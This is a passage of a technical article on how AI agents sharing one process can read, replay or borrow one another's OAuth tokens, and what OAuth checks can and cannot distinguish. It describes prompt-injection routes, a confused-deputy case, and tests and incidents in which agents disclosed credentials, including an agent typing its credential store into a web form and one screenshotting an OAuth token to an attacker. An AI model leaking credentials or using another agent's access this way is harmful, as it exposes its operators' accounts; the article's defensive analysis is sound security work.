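# Credential reuse between AI agents that share a process

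## AI agents in one process and the tokens they carry

An AI agent is a program component in which a language model chooses which tools to call and with what arguments. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that reads a file or sends a request to a web service. Many applications divide their work among several agents. To reach outside services, the agents need credentials, which are anything that proves a right of access, such as an API key, a token or a private key. Credential reuse happens when one agent obtains a credential meant for another, or becomes able to use it without obtaining it, and the service carries out the request as usual.

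In *Agentic JWT*, Goswami (2025) built a Python program with four agents that patches software. When a developer pushes a change to a code repository, the program checks the third-party packages the code depends on for known vulnerabilities. A supervisor routes the work and calls no outside service itself. A planner reads the repository's manifests (the files that list its packages) on GitHub, fetches known vulnerabilities from the public database osv.dev, and decides what to fix first. A classifier identifies each manifest's package ecosystem, for which it needs only a list from osv.dev. A patcher edits the files, opens a pull request and merges it, and is the only agent that needs permission to write to the repository.

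Permission to write to GitHub takes the form of a token, a string of characters stored in the memory of a program that also runs the classifier. If the classifier sends the token to GitHub with a request to change a file, GitHub changes the file because the token is valid and has write permission.

### What the parts of a process share

A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces the idea to timesharing machines, on which many programs had to share the same hardware. Each process gets its own set of memory addresses, which the operating system maps to different parts of the physical memory, so a program ordinarily has no address for another program's data. Even when one script starts several programs in a row, none can read the others' memory.

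Agents that run in the same process, or co-resident agents, share its memory with no barrier between them. In Python, any function can read any object to which it can find a reference, and a leading underscore in a variable's name marks it as private only by convention. Co-resident agents also share environment variables, which are short named values that a program receives when it starts. Operators often put API keys there, and all code in the process can read them. Agents may also share open connections. A program may set up one network client at the start with its token already attached, and any function that uses this client sends the token without having to read it.

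The process also runs under a single operating-system account, so its parts can open the same files. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, observes that credentials commonly sit in a file named .env, and that a tool's code inherits the agent's file-system access. Unlike memory access, file access depends on the account, so moving the classifier into a second process under the same account would hide the patcher's memory from it but not the .env file.

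### Why agents end up in the same process

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that calls the model and passes work between agents. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), each agent is an object in a tree. The developer gives a parent agent a list of children, and code can move from a child to its parent or find any descendant by name. Agents in the same session read and write a shared store called `session.state`, even when they run in parallel.

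Google's ADK guide *Introduction to A2A* recommends local sub-agents for organising code, for frequent fast operations and for tasks that need access to the main agent's internal state. These sub-agents run "within the same application process" and communicate directly in memory. The guide suggests using a remote agent, a separate service reached over a network, when the agent already stands alone, is maintained by another team, uses another programming language or needs a formal contract. It does not list keeping credentials separate as a reason to use a remote agent.

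OpenAI's Agents SDK achieves a similar result with a different mechanism. OpenAI's *Context management* explains that the developer creates a Python object and passes it to a run, and every tool call in that run receives it. Tools can read the object, write to it and call its methods. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* lists database clients and information about the authenticated user among its typical contents. The SDK never sends the object to the language model, and a model cannot repeat a secret it has not received. However, this does not protect secrets from a tool's code, which receives the whole object.

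Microsoft's frameworks can run agents in one process or across several. *Agent Runtime Environments*, part of Microsoft's AutoGen documentation, describes a distributed runtime and a standalone runtime, the latter for applications whose agents all run in one process. Microsoft (2026) presents in-process execution as the quickest way to run a workflow in its newer Agent Framework.

Some frameworks advertise isolation, but it limits only what they pass to a model or tool. LangChain starts each call to a subagent with a clean context window, the text that a model reads before it answers. This keeps one agent's conversation out of another's but doesn't affect what the program's code can find in memory. *Runtime and Tool Context*, from Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, names API credentials and access tokens among the values that a developer may pass through an agent's run.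 The SDK separates shared state from values meant for a particular tool, so that a tool receives only what it needs. This is a better default, but any tool's code can still read the process's environment variables and files.

These documents show that running agents together in one process is easy and that framework makers often recommend it. How serious the problem is in practice depends a good deal on how many deployed systems run agents with different rights in one process, which the documents do not show.

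### OAuth 2.0 and the bearer token

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program get limited access to someone's data without their password. It defines four roles. The resource owner can grant access, and in the example this is the company that owns the repository. The client is the application that requests access, here the whole Python program, including all four agents. The authorization server issues tokens to the client. The resource server, here GitHub's API, receives a token with each request and accepts or refuses the request.

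*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the usual sequence. The client asks the resource owner for approval and receives an authorization grant. It exchanges the grant at the authorization server for an access token, which is a short-lived credential. It then presents the token to the resource server, which validates it and serves the request. In some cases a client can skip the first step and obtain a token with its own credentials. Goswami's program did this in its baseline runs, as background services commonly do.

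An access token carries two limits. Its scope lists the kinds of action that it permits, in names that the authorization server chooses, and its expiry sets the moment at which it stops working. Many authorization servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs, which are sets of named fields with a digital signature. These are the main fields of a decoded token that Goswami gives as an illustration:

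```json
{
  "sub": "vulnerability_scanner_v2.1",
  "aud": "api.github.com",
  "iat": 1719570900,
  "exp": 1719571200,
  "scope": "read:code write:report"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the token's subject, here the application, and `aud` identifies the service the authorization server issued the token for. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry in seconds, here 300 seconds apart. This token lets its holder read code and write reports. The patcher would need a stronger token, with a scope such as `repo:write`. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025) uses that scope name in a technical specification built around the same four agents. Any change to a token invalidates its signature, so the classifier cannot add `repo:write` to a weaker token, but the signature offers no protection if the classifier picks up a token that already has that scope.

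None of the token's fields identifies an agent. A developer could request one token for the planner and another with more permissions for the patcher, but both would still identify the application. South (2025) notes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent's identity today is often "just a client ID", the identifier under which an application registers with the authorization server. In the patching program, four agents share one client ID.

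The client sends its token in a request header, after the word "Bearer". Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in the same ways as any other holder. The sender does not have to prove that it holds a cryptographic key. The token must therefore be kept from unauthorized parties, and Jones and Hardt call for protecting it both in transport and in storage. Their specification requires an encrypted connection, which protects the token in transport, but agents in one process store their tokens in memory that they share.

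Short token lifetimes help less against an agent in the same process than against an outside thief. The token in the sample response in Jones and Hardt's specification lasts an hour, and Goswami's lasts five minutes, but an agent in the same process can use a token as soon as it arrives and then take the next one. In the security literature, replay means that a party presents a valid token again when nobody issued it to that party. The term fits a little awkwardly here because the authorization server issued the token to the client, and the classifier is part of the client, so under OAuth it is not an outsider.

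### Agents as a threat to one another

Programmers have long known that one library in a program can read another's variables. They have mostly accepted this because a library does what its code specifies, and a reviewer can read that code beforehand. Code review is less reliable for an agent such as the classifier, whose next action depends on how a model responds to text that nobody has reviewed.

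Writing about OAuth in September 2025, Goswami concluded that existing ways to limit and delegate access can record who acts for whom, or prove that a sender holds a key, but do not prevent agents in the same process from presenting the same bearer token. His threat model therefore treats each agent in a process as a possible threat to the others. He proposed Agentic JWT, an OAuth extension that gives each agent in a client its own identity, token and key. The December 2025 specification lists replay by another agent in the same client process among the gaps it is meant to close. Goswami (2026) posted a revision in June, and the specification remains an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard.

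He ran the four-agent program with ordinary OAuth tokens and reports that all twelve threats on his list were present. He gives no counts of attempts and successes, and leaves the full results to a later journal paper. The claim that agents in one process can use one another's tokens hardly depends on those results, since it follows from the definition of a bearer token and the way a process works. How often agents would actually misuse the tokens is an empirical question that his report does not answer. *Agent Authenticator*, a 2026 proposal for keeping agents' keys in hardware, criticizes bearer credentials more broadly. It describes what agents get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", where "ambient" means available to any code running in the same environment.

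An agent can become a threat in more than one way. It may be hostile by design, for instance when a developer installs a ready-made classifier from a stranger and the package contains code to steal tokens. It may be merely faulty. Suppose that two agents run in parallel and both save their current token in the common store under the name `token`: the classifier may then pick up the patcher's by accident. (Google advises distinct names for parallel agents in ADK, to avoid collisions of this sort.)

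An attacker may also mislead the model through the text it reads. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart, so it can sometimes be made to follow instructions hidden in the material. This attack is called prompt injection. The patching program is exposed to it because its job requires reading manifests and vulnerability reports, which contain text written by outsiders. A sentence in a package's description field could be enough to make the classifier follow an attacker's instructions.

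An attacker's capabilities matter more than its motive when judging a remedy. These capabilities fall into four levels, each including those of the level before.

| Level | What the attacker can do | What this allows in the patching program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write text and call the tools that the developer gave the agent | The classifier writes a false finding that leads the patcher to change the wrong file |
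| 2 | Reach shared state through those tools, such as logs, files, caches or environment variables | The classifier reads the patcher's token in a debug log or a settings file |
| 3 | Run code of its choice inside the shared process | The classifier takes the token from memory, or sends a request through the patcher's network client |
| 4 | Control the operating-system account or the machine | The attacker inspects the program from outside, or replaces it with an altered copy |

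At level 1, a low-privilege classifier tricks the patcher into modifying critical system files and never touches a token itself. The Agentic JWT specification opens with this case. The request that reaches GitHub comes from the patcher, the agent that is supposed to send it. Security researchers call the patcher here a confused deputy, meaning a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

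Whether an agent is at level 1 or level 3 depends much more on its tools than on its model. A classifier that can only query osv.dev stays at level 1 however thoroughly an attacker misleads it. If the developer adds a tool that executes Python inside the process, a successful attack puts the same classifier at level 3. An attacker who writes a malicious tool doesn't need prompt injection. According to *MalTool*, a tool's code usually does not receive the user's prompt unless the agent passes it on, but it does inherit the agent's access to files and stored credentials. That access is at least level 2. If the framework runs tools as functions in the shared process, the attacker reaches level 3 on the first call.

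## How one agent gets the use of another's credential

An agent can benefit from another agent's token by reading, replaying or borrowing it. An agent reads a token when the token's characters reach its model or code. It replays a token by presenting it again in a new request. It borrows a token by getting shared code to attach the token to a request, which it can do without seeing the token.

In the patching program, the classifier reads the patcher's GitHub token if it opens a debug log containing the token. To replay the token, the classifier also needs a tool that can send GitHub a request with a header of its choice, which a classifier that can only query osv.dev lacks. It could still copy the token into its findings, and if the patcher pastes those findings into a public pull request, an outsider can replay the token from another machine. To borrow the token, the classifier only has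 to call a function that already sends authenticated requests.

### One credential for all agents

A developer may configure a single credential for the whole program. Suppose one GitHub token with the scope `repo:write` serves both the patcher and the planner, which only needs to read manifests. Every call the planner makes to GitHub then carries write access that only the patcher needs. An attacker at level 1 can exploit this, but only as far as the planner's tools allow. If the planner can only fetch named files, it can't change anything, whatever the token permits, but if it has a general-purpose tool that accepts any method, address and content, an attacker could mislead it into rewriting the repository.

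OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform launched in November 2025, lets agents share credentials by default. Its *Auth credential semantics* describes a private credential store for each agent and another store that all agents share. When an agent has no account of its own for a service, OpenClaw looks one up in the shared store when it is needed, without copying the secret into the agent's private store.

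An operator can also copy credentials to a new agent. OpenClaw copies API keys and plain tokens unless the operator forbids it. By default it does not copy OAuth logins, because these contain a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens, and some refresh tokens work only once. It never copies an account that has a DPoP key (DPoP is an OAuth extension that ties a token to a private key). When OpenClaw doesn't copy an account, the secret stays in one place, but other agents can still use the account through the shared store until they sign in separately. For an agent that needs an independent account, OpenClaw recommends a separate OAuth login.

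Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup* describes its author's own setup, in which 15 agents shared a single gateway, the central OpenClaw process, and the 14 secrets loaded into it. The work agents could see a personal Telegram bot token, and the consulting agents "could theoretically" read a personal key for the note-taking service Notion. The author lists what the agents could reach but does not report that any agent used a key meant for another.

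Two wider measurements suggest that fixed keys are common. Research by the security company Token Security found that 51% of the external actions of agentic chatbots use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth, according to its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. Agents that call the same tool often use the same fixed key, so these figures make sharing likely. They do not measure how many programs give one key to agents that should have different rights.

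Agents can share a credential without sharing a process. According to SciTeX's *Claude Code credential & settings files*, all the agents on one of its machines run in separate terminal sessions but inherit the same credential files. The account is therefore tied to the machine rather than to any particular agent.

### A shared client or cache that attaches the wrong token

Even if a developer obtains a separate token for each agent, the code that sends requests can attach the wrong one. If the agents share a network client and the patcher sets its token as the client's default header, the classifier's next request also carries the patcher's token. When the agents run in parallel, which token a request carries may depend on timing. The classifier might set its own weak token, and the patcher might replace it just before the classifier's request is sent.

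A token cache can cause the same mistake. Programs usually store a token under a label and reuse it until it expires, to avoid asking the authorization server for a new one each time. Suppose the label consists of the client ID and the service name. The planner and the patcher share a client ID and both call GitHub, so they look under the same label, and the planner may get the patcher's token. A safer label would also include the agent and the scope.

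This can happen without an attacker, and a misled agent at level 1 can take advantage of it. It may also go unnoticed for a long time, because nothing fails when the planner receives the patcher's stronger token by mistake. The reverse mistake is easier to notice, since GitHub refuses to merge the change when the patcher has only the planner's weak token, and somebody investigates.

An agent can also use another's login through a shared database connection. Many databases check a login once, when a program opens a connection, and then accept later commands on that connection without checking again. Programs commonly keep a pool of open connections for reuse. If the pool gives the classifier a connection on which the patcher logged in, the classifier's commands run under the patcher's login.

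Widely used software has mixed up callers that shared an object. *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a security advisory GitHub published in February, describes two related faults in the official TypeScript library for MCP. Both arose when a developer used one object to serve several clients at the same time.

One fault concerned the transport, the object that carries messages between client and server. It keeps a table that matches each request number to the connection waiting for the answer. Clients normally number their requests from zero, so two clients can easily send requests with the same number. If they share a transport, the second client's entry overwrites the first's, and the answer to the first client's request goes to the second client.

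The other fault involved the server object, which stores only one current transport and replaces it whenever a new client connects. A tool that reports progress while it works may then send its messages to the wrong client. The library raises an error unless the request numbers happen to match, in which case the wrong client receives the messages.

The faults affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) gives them a severity of 7.1 out of 10. Version 1.26.0 raises an error when a developer reuses either object unsafely. The clients were separate callers of one server, not agents sharing a process. Responses and other messages could leak between them, but an access token would leak only if a message contained one. GitHub's advisory describes how a leak can occur but does not report an actual one. The case is relevant to token caches because the library used a label,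 the request number, that did not distinguish one caller from another.

An older incident, in March 2023, did expose user data. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces it to redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's server used to reach a cache of user information. The library kept a shared pool of connections, each working as a queue for requests and a queue for responses. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover data had the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted another user's data as valid.

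A change to the server on 20 March made cancellations much more frequent. Some users saw the titles of other users' conversations. The fault may also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, though OpenAI believed that very few people's details reached someone else. The data belonged to users, and no agent obtained another's token. OpenAI corrected the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. A token cache could make a similar check for agents if the program can reliably tell which agent made the request.

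### Environment variables and configuration files

An agent at level 2 can read credentials that the operator left in ordinary places. In the patching program, the classifier might have a file-reading tool for inspecting manifests. If the tool accepts any path, the classifier can also open the program's .env file and read the patcher's token. A tool that runs shell commands can usually print the environment variables too.

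The classifier may do this without any harmful instruction. A file tool often returns a whole file, so an agent that needs one setting receives every setting stored beside it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that needed a single GitLab token but read the entire configuration file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and leaked production passwords and HR tokens. When it could not find its configuration file, it read all the environment variables instead. The security vendor NordLayer observed this in one assistant, with no second agent involved, but the case shows that an agent can gather credentials it doesn't need while trying to do an ordinary job.

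Agent tools also write secrets into files themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer before it runs a command and offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again". If the developer accepts, it saves the exact command, including any password or token in it, in a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, containing 2,539 sensitive secrets from 1,994 repositories. Apiiro measured public exposure, but any agent that later works in the project folder and has a file tool can also read the secrets saved there.

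An agent may still be able to reach a secret after it is deleted from one file, because copies may exist elsewhere. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* uses data from 6,943 machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious software package that spread through developers' accounts. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine places per secret.

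Automated build systems create a similar exposure, since they often supply secrets to a job through its environment. *Agent Authenticator* describes a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, in which an attacker hid instructions in the title of a pull request. Several coding agents running in build systems followed the instructions and leaked repository secrets through the code host itself. The secrets went to an outsider, so this is not a case of one agent using another's credential.

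### Prompts, conversation state and logs

A credential can also spread through the text that agents exchange and the records that a program keeps. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user pastes a key into a chat, or a developer writes one into a system prompt or a tool's configuration. The program then copies the key into the conversation history, execution logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages. Any of these copies can later reach an agent that was never meant to have the key.

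The attacker level depends on where the copy ends up. If the framework includes the token in the text it gives the classifier's model, the classifier reads it without calling a tool, which is level 1. If the token is in a log or a trace (a detailed record of an agent's steps), the classifier needs a tool that can open that record, which is level 2.

A credential printed to a log can also end up in an agent's conversation. Suppose a developer investigating a fault adds a line that prints the headers of every GitHub request, including the patcher's token. If the framework includes a tool's printed output in the result it returns to the model, as some do, the token enters the patcher's conversation. If the supervisor later passes that conversation to the classifier, the classifier's model receives the token as well.

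Chen and Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found that agent skills, which are add-ons that combine instructions with code, leak credentials mainly through debugging output, because agent frameworks feed printed output into the model's context. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226. They searched the code for secrets, ran skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and compared what developers had intended with what the skills did. They found 1,708 security issues in 520 skills, about 3% of the sample. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities.

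The study covers leaks from a skill to the model that uses it. Whether the secret then reaches a second agent depends on how the program shares conversations and logs, which Chen and Zhang did not set out to measure. They found 76.3% of cases only by analyzing the written instructions and the code together, so a scanner that inspects only the code would miss many of them.

Filtering secrets out of logs helps but is unreliable. Secret scanners look for known key formats or long random strings. Apiiro noted that two popular scanners mostly miss passwords typed into ordinary commands, because they look like any other word. A log filter that uses the same method would miss them too.

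### Objects in memory

At level 3, an attacker can run code inside the shared process and no longer needs a developer to be careless. Even if the patcher's token appears in no file, log or prompt, it has to be in memory when the program sends it.

Python gives code many ways to find another agent's token in the same process. A function can list the loaded modules and follow references from one object to the next. It can also get many of the existing objects from Python's memory manager and inspect the local variables of functions that are still running. Encrypting the token in memory makes the search harder, but the program must decrypt it before use, and the decryption code and key are usually in the same process.

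Other languages offer somewhat more protection. In JavaScript, for example, a variable inside a function can be inaccessible to the rest of the program. But other code in the same process may still be able to read a token stored this way by replacing a shared function that the token later passes through. That code can also use the token without reading it, by calling the patcher's network client directly to send any request.

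This route follows from how the languages work, but an agent can use it only if its code runs in the shared process. Some products run model-written code in a separate sandbox, where it cannot reach the main program's objects. Files or network clients that the sandbox shares with the program may still give it access.

### Why hiding the token from the model is not enough

An agent can borrow another agent's token without seeing it. The model only has to choose a tool and its arguments, and the tool's code supplies the token. Developers are often told to keep secrets out of the model's context. This stops an agent from getting a token through prompts, and through logs if nobody prints the token, but it does not prevent borrowing.

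Kenney and colleagues demonstrate this clearly, although they built their system to protect credentials, not to show a weakness. They work for Corvic AI, whose product keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox where an agent's code runs. When the code sends a request to an approved service, a trusted component adds the credential on the way. In one test, code that held no credential and set no authorization header requested the current user's identity from GitHub, which responded as it would to any logged-in user. In a related test, the researchers found no secrets in 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations.

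The agent's code could therefore use a GitHub account without access to its token. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with no secret can still carry out a destructive operation if the account has permission for it. On a scale that runs to 25, they estimated that the vault lowers the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the risk from a connection with too many rights only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the judgement of a vendor's staff. The tests used 16 probes, gave the sandbox one connection at a time, and did not involve two agents with different rights.

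Now suppose the developer of the patching program removes the GitHub token from every prompt, log and file, and keeps it only inside a network client. To save work, the developer also registers one general GitHub tool for all four agents. An attacker uses a package description to mislead the classifier into calling the tool to merge a change. The client attaches the token, and GitHub merges the change. The token was never in the model's input, and a scan of the program's records for leaked secrets would find nothing.

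To prevent this, the developer could give the classifier a narrower tool or check which agent is calling before the client attaches the token. At level 3, the classifier can bypass a narrower tool by calling the client directly, and it may be able to bypass the check too.

An attacker can do harm without obtaining a token, as in a 2025 incident that *Agent Authenticator* also lists. The attacker planted instructions in an issue on a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue then copied material from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. The agent's token was valid for every repository the user could access. The agent was using the token assigned to it, so this was not borrowing between agents, but hiding the token from the model would not have prevented the leak.

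When the classifier borrows the patcher's token, the patcher's model makes no decision and may not be running. Borrowing therefore differs from persuading the patcher to act.

### Tests and incidents involving exposed credentials

There is very little direct evidence of one agent using another's token inside a shared process. Goswami's baseline run comes closest, but Goswami gives no counts. The agents in the Trilogy AI setup also shared a process, but no misuse was reported. Most of the remaining evidence is about agents that disclosed credentials they could access, or attackers who collected them.

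Researchers at Okta, which sells identity management software, tested OpenClaw agents with several models. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes an agent that ran on an uncensored model and had to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. The agent entered its whole credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, in the email address field, although nobody had told it to reveal them.

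Another test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account through which the user controlled the agent. The agent agreed to show an OAuth token in a terminal window instead of in the chat, on the grounds that this was safer. The attacker then reset the agent, which erased its memory of displaying the token, and asked it for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent the screenshot to the chat with the token visible.

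In a test closer to replay, the researchers asked an agent to search the social network X on a computer where a test account was already logged in. The agent opened a separate browser profile that did not have the login. It then accepted a suggestion to take the cookies, which prove that a user has logged in, from one browser and insert them into the other. The attempt failed for technical reasons. In all these cases the credentials came from a user or from the agent's own store, and Kirk and Daly describe no test in which one agent used another's token. They report individual outcomes, which can't show how often such behaviour occurs. Some of the Claude-based agents noticed risky requests and refused them.

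*CredLeakBench* (2026) tests more systematically whether agents send credentials to illegitimate destinations. All seven models tested leaked credentials, both when a user had asked them to log in somewhere and when they were monitoring an inbox unprompted. Explicitly verifying the destination could reduce leaks and help agents complete legitimate tasks. Such checks are useful against phishing, but they would not help much in the patching program, where the classifier would send the patcher's token to GitHub, a legitimate destination.

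Once an agent discloses a credential, an outsider can quickly replay it. The research organisation METR left an agent dashboard exposed, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. An attacker found it, prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. Google also observed an attacker who used several agents in a credential-harvesting campaign, according to the same article. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours and obtained thousands of credentials. Those agents were following the attacker's instructions to collect secrets from other organisations, not from one another.

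The largest of these cases hardly depended on agents. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware searched developers' machines for tokens and keys in files and environment variables and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid when the company checked. *Agent Authenticator* traces these secrets to 1,079 developer machines, and GitGuardian's own summary also refers to 1,079 systems. In GitGuardian's detailed analysis, however, 1,079 is the number of upload repositories that contained at least one secret, so the number of machines is uncertain.

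The malware also tried to make AI tools on the victims' machines search for secrets. GitGuardian found 366 systems where it had targeted these tools, and on 95 of them the tool wrote the requested list of files. Many tools seem to have refused, some explicitly. A day after the first thefts, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. The malware and the AI tools ran on the same machine in separate processes, and *Agent Authenticator* attributes the thefts to tokens and keys on disk that any local process could read.

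## What standard OAuth checks, and why it cannot tell two agents in one client apart

GitHub must decide whether to carry out a request based on the request alone, regardless of how the classifier got the patcher's token. Suppose the classifier has copied the token from a debug log and has a tool that can send any web request. The classifier then asks GitHub to replace `requirements.txt`, which lists the repository's Python packages.

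GitHub's real tokens have no readable content, and GitHub looks them up in its own records. The checks are easier to follow with a signed JWT, so suppose that GitHub accepts this one:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "client_id": "patching-program",
  "aud": "api.github.com",
  "iat": 1719570900,
  "exp": 1719571200,
  "scope": "repo:write"
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the authorization server that issued the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines `client_id` as the identifier of the client that requested the token.

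### The classifier's request, check by check

GitHub first verifies the signature with the authorization server's public key. The server computed the signature from the token's fields with the matching private key. The classifier copied the token without changing it, so the signature is valid. GitHub then checks the issuer, `auth.example.com`, which is one of the authorization servers it trusts.

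The audience check also succeeds, because the token is for `api.github.com` and the classifier sent it there. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues), the current security guidance for OAuth, requires a resource server to check the audience on every request when a token has a restricted audience. The token has not expired, because the request arrives at 1719571000, 100 seconds after the token was issued and 200 seconds before it expires. Finally, replacing a file requires write permission, which the token's `repo:write` scope grants, so GitHub replaces the file.

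GitHub applied its checks correctly, but they cannot tell the two agents apart because the patcher could have sent the same request, byte for byte. The network address doesn't help either, since both agents run on the same machine. Making these checks stricter would not change this. An OAuth extension can separate the agents only if it adds something to the request that the patcher can produce and the classifier cannot.

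### Client credentials

A client usually has to authenticate before the authorization server gives it a token. It can send a shared secret or sign a message with a private key. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend the private key, partly because the authorization server then doesn't have to store a client secret that could leak.

Client authentication keeps strangers from requesting tokens in the program's name. It takes place between the program and the authorization server and does not involve GitHub. It also proves only that the request came from the patching program. If the classifier can read the program's client secret, it can request a new token with the scope `repo:write` instead of taking the patcher's. The authorization server will issue the token because the program is entitled to that scope.

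Requesting a weak token for the planner and a strong one for the patcher gives only limited protection, because the authorization server sets its limits for each client, not each agent. A program registered as one client must have permission for everything that any of its agents needs, so only the program's own code decides which agent gets which token.

### Narrower permissions

Scopes are often broad. `repo:write` might cover every file in every repository the company owns. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise authorization servers to restrict a token to particular resources and actions. They name two parameters a client can use to ask for this, the ordinary `scope` and `authorization_details`. The second comes from an extension called rich authorization requests and lets the client describe the access it wants in structured fields. The patcher could ask for permission only to edit `requirements.txt`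 in one repository.

A classifier that took this token could damage only one file, and this limit holds at every attacker level as long as the attacker cannot obtain a broader token. The token still works for the classifier, because `authorization_details` describes what the holder may do but does not identify the holder.

### Audience restriction and MCP

A client that calls several services can request a separate token for each. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines a request parameter that identifies the service the client wants to reach. The authorization server can then put that service in the token's `aud` field, and every other service should refuse the token.

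Audience restriction protects against a dishonest or compromised service. Suppose an attacker sets up a false vulnerability database and persuades the planner to send it a token. If the token's audience is the false database's address, the attacker cannot use it at GitHub. The restriction would also catch a cache that returned a token for the wrong service. But the classifier in the example sends a GitHub token to GitHub, which the audience field permits.

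MCP has adopted much of standard OAuth for connections between agents and tools. South recounts that MCP originally had no authentication, and that by October 2025 its community had settled on OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth still under development. MCP also requires PKCE, which checks that the program redeeming a login code is the one that began the login. All four agents belong to that program, so PKCE does not distinguish them.

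An MCP server that offers GitHub tools must then make its own request to GitHub. South notes that MCP had not fully standardized how the server should authenticate for this second request, and that developers often wrote their own solutions. If the server uses one GitHub credential for all callers, GitHub receives only that credential and cannot tell the planner from the patcher. The MCP server can tell them apart only if they connect to it with different credentials.

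### Token exchange and the actor field

Token exchange comes closest to recording which agent is acting. A client sends the authorization server a token it already has and receives a new one, which may have narrower permissions or be meant for a different service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues distinguish two uses. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the original party, so the service cannot detect that someone else is acting. In delegation, it identifies both the original party and the actor.

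To request delegation, the client sends a `subject_token` for the party it represents and can add an `actor_token` for the party that will act. The authorization server may then put the actor in a field called `act`. If the supervisor delegated a job to the patcher, the new token could contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "company-engineering",
  "client_id": "patching-program",
  "scope": "repo:write",
  "act": {
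    "sub": "patcher",
    "act": { "sub": "supervisor" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` is the current actor, here the patcher, and the inner one is the actor before it. GitHub could use the outer field to admit the patcher and refuse the classifier, but it may not use the inner field for such decisions. Jones and colleagues require a service to decide based on the token's main fields and the current actor, and they describe earlier actors as "informational only". If the token recorded that the classifier had passed the job to the patcher, the standard would not allow GitHub to refuse the request because of the classifier's part in it.

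The `act` field has a more basic weakness when agents share a process. If the token is a bearer token, GitHub does not check that the sender is the actor named in it. If a classifier took the token above and used it, GitHub's log would wrongly name the patcher, whereas without the `act` field it would identify only the program.

The authorization server also has to identify the actor. A token can carry a `may_act` field that lists who may act for its subject, so the server could refuse an exchange in which the classifier is the actor. But the patcher's actor token comes from the same process as the request, and a classifier that can read that token can present it to pass as the patcher. Jones and colleagues leave these trust questions to each deployment. An exchange also doesn't normally invalidate the original token, so a broad token may remain in memory beside its narrow replacement.

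### Proof of possession

Mutual TLS and DPoP both require the sender to prove that it holds a private key. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that authorization and resource servers use one of them, or a similar mechanism, so that a stolen token is useless by itself.

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Ordinarily only the server presents a certificate. Under mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves, while the connection is being set up, that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) describes how the authorization server can put a hash of the client's certificate in the access token. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice nobody can find other data with the same hash. The resource server must check that the client's certificate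 on the connection matches the hash in the token, and reject the request if it doesn't.

An outsider with the token but not the private key cannot open a suitable connection, but an agent in the same process may not need to open one. The client proves that it holds the private key when it sets up the connection, and that proof covers every later request on the connection. If the agents share a network client that reuses open connections, the classifier's request can travel over one that was already set up with the right certificate.

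DPoP ties the proof to each request instead of to the connection. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps, which are easy to follow using the patching program as an example.

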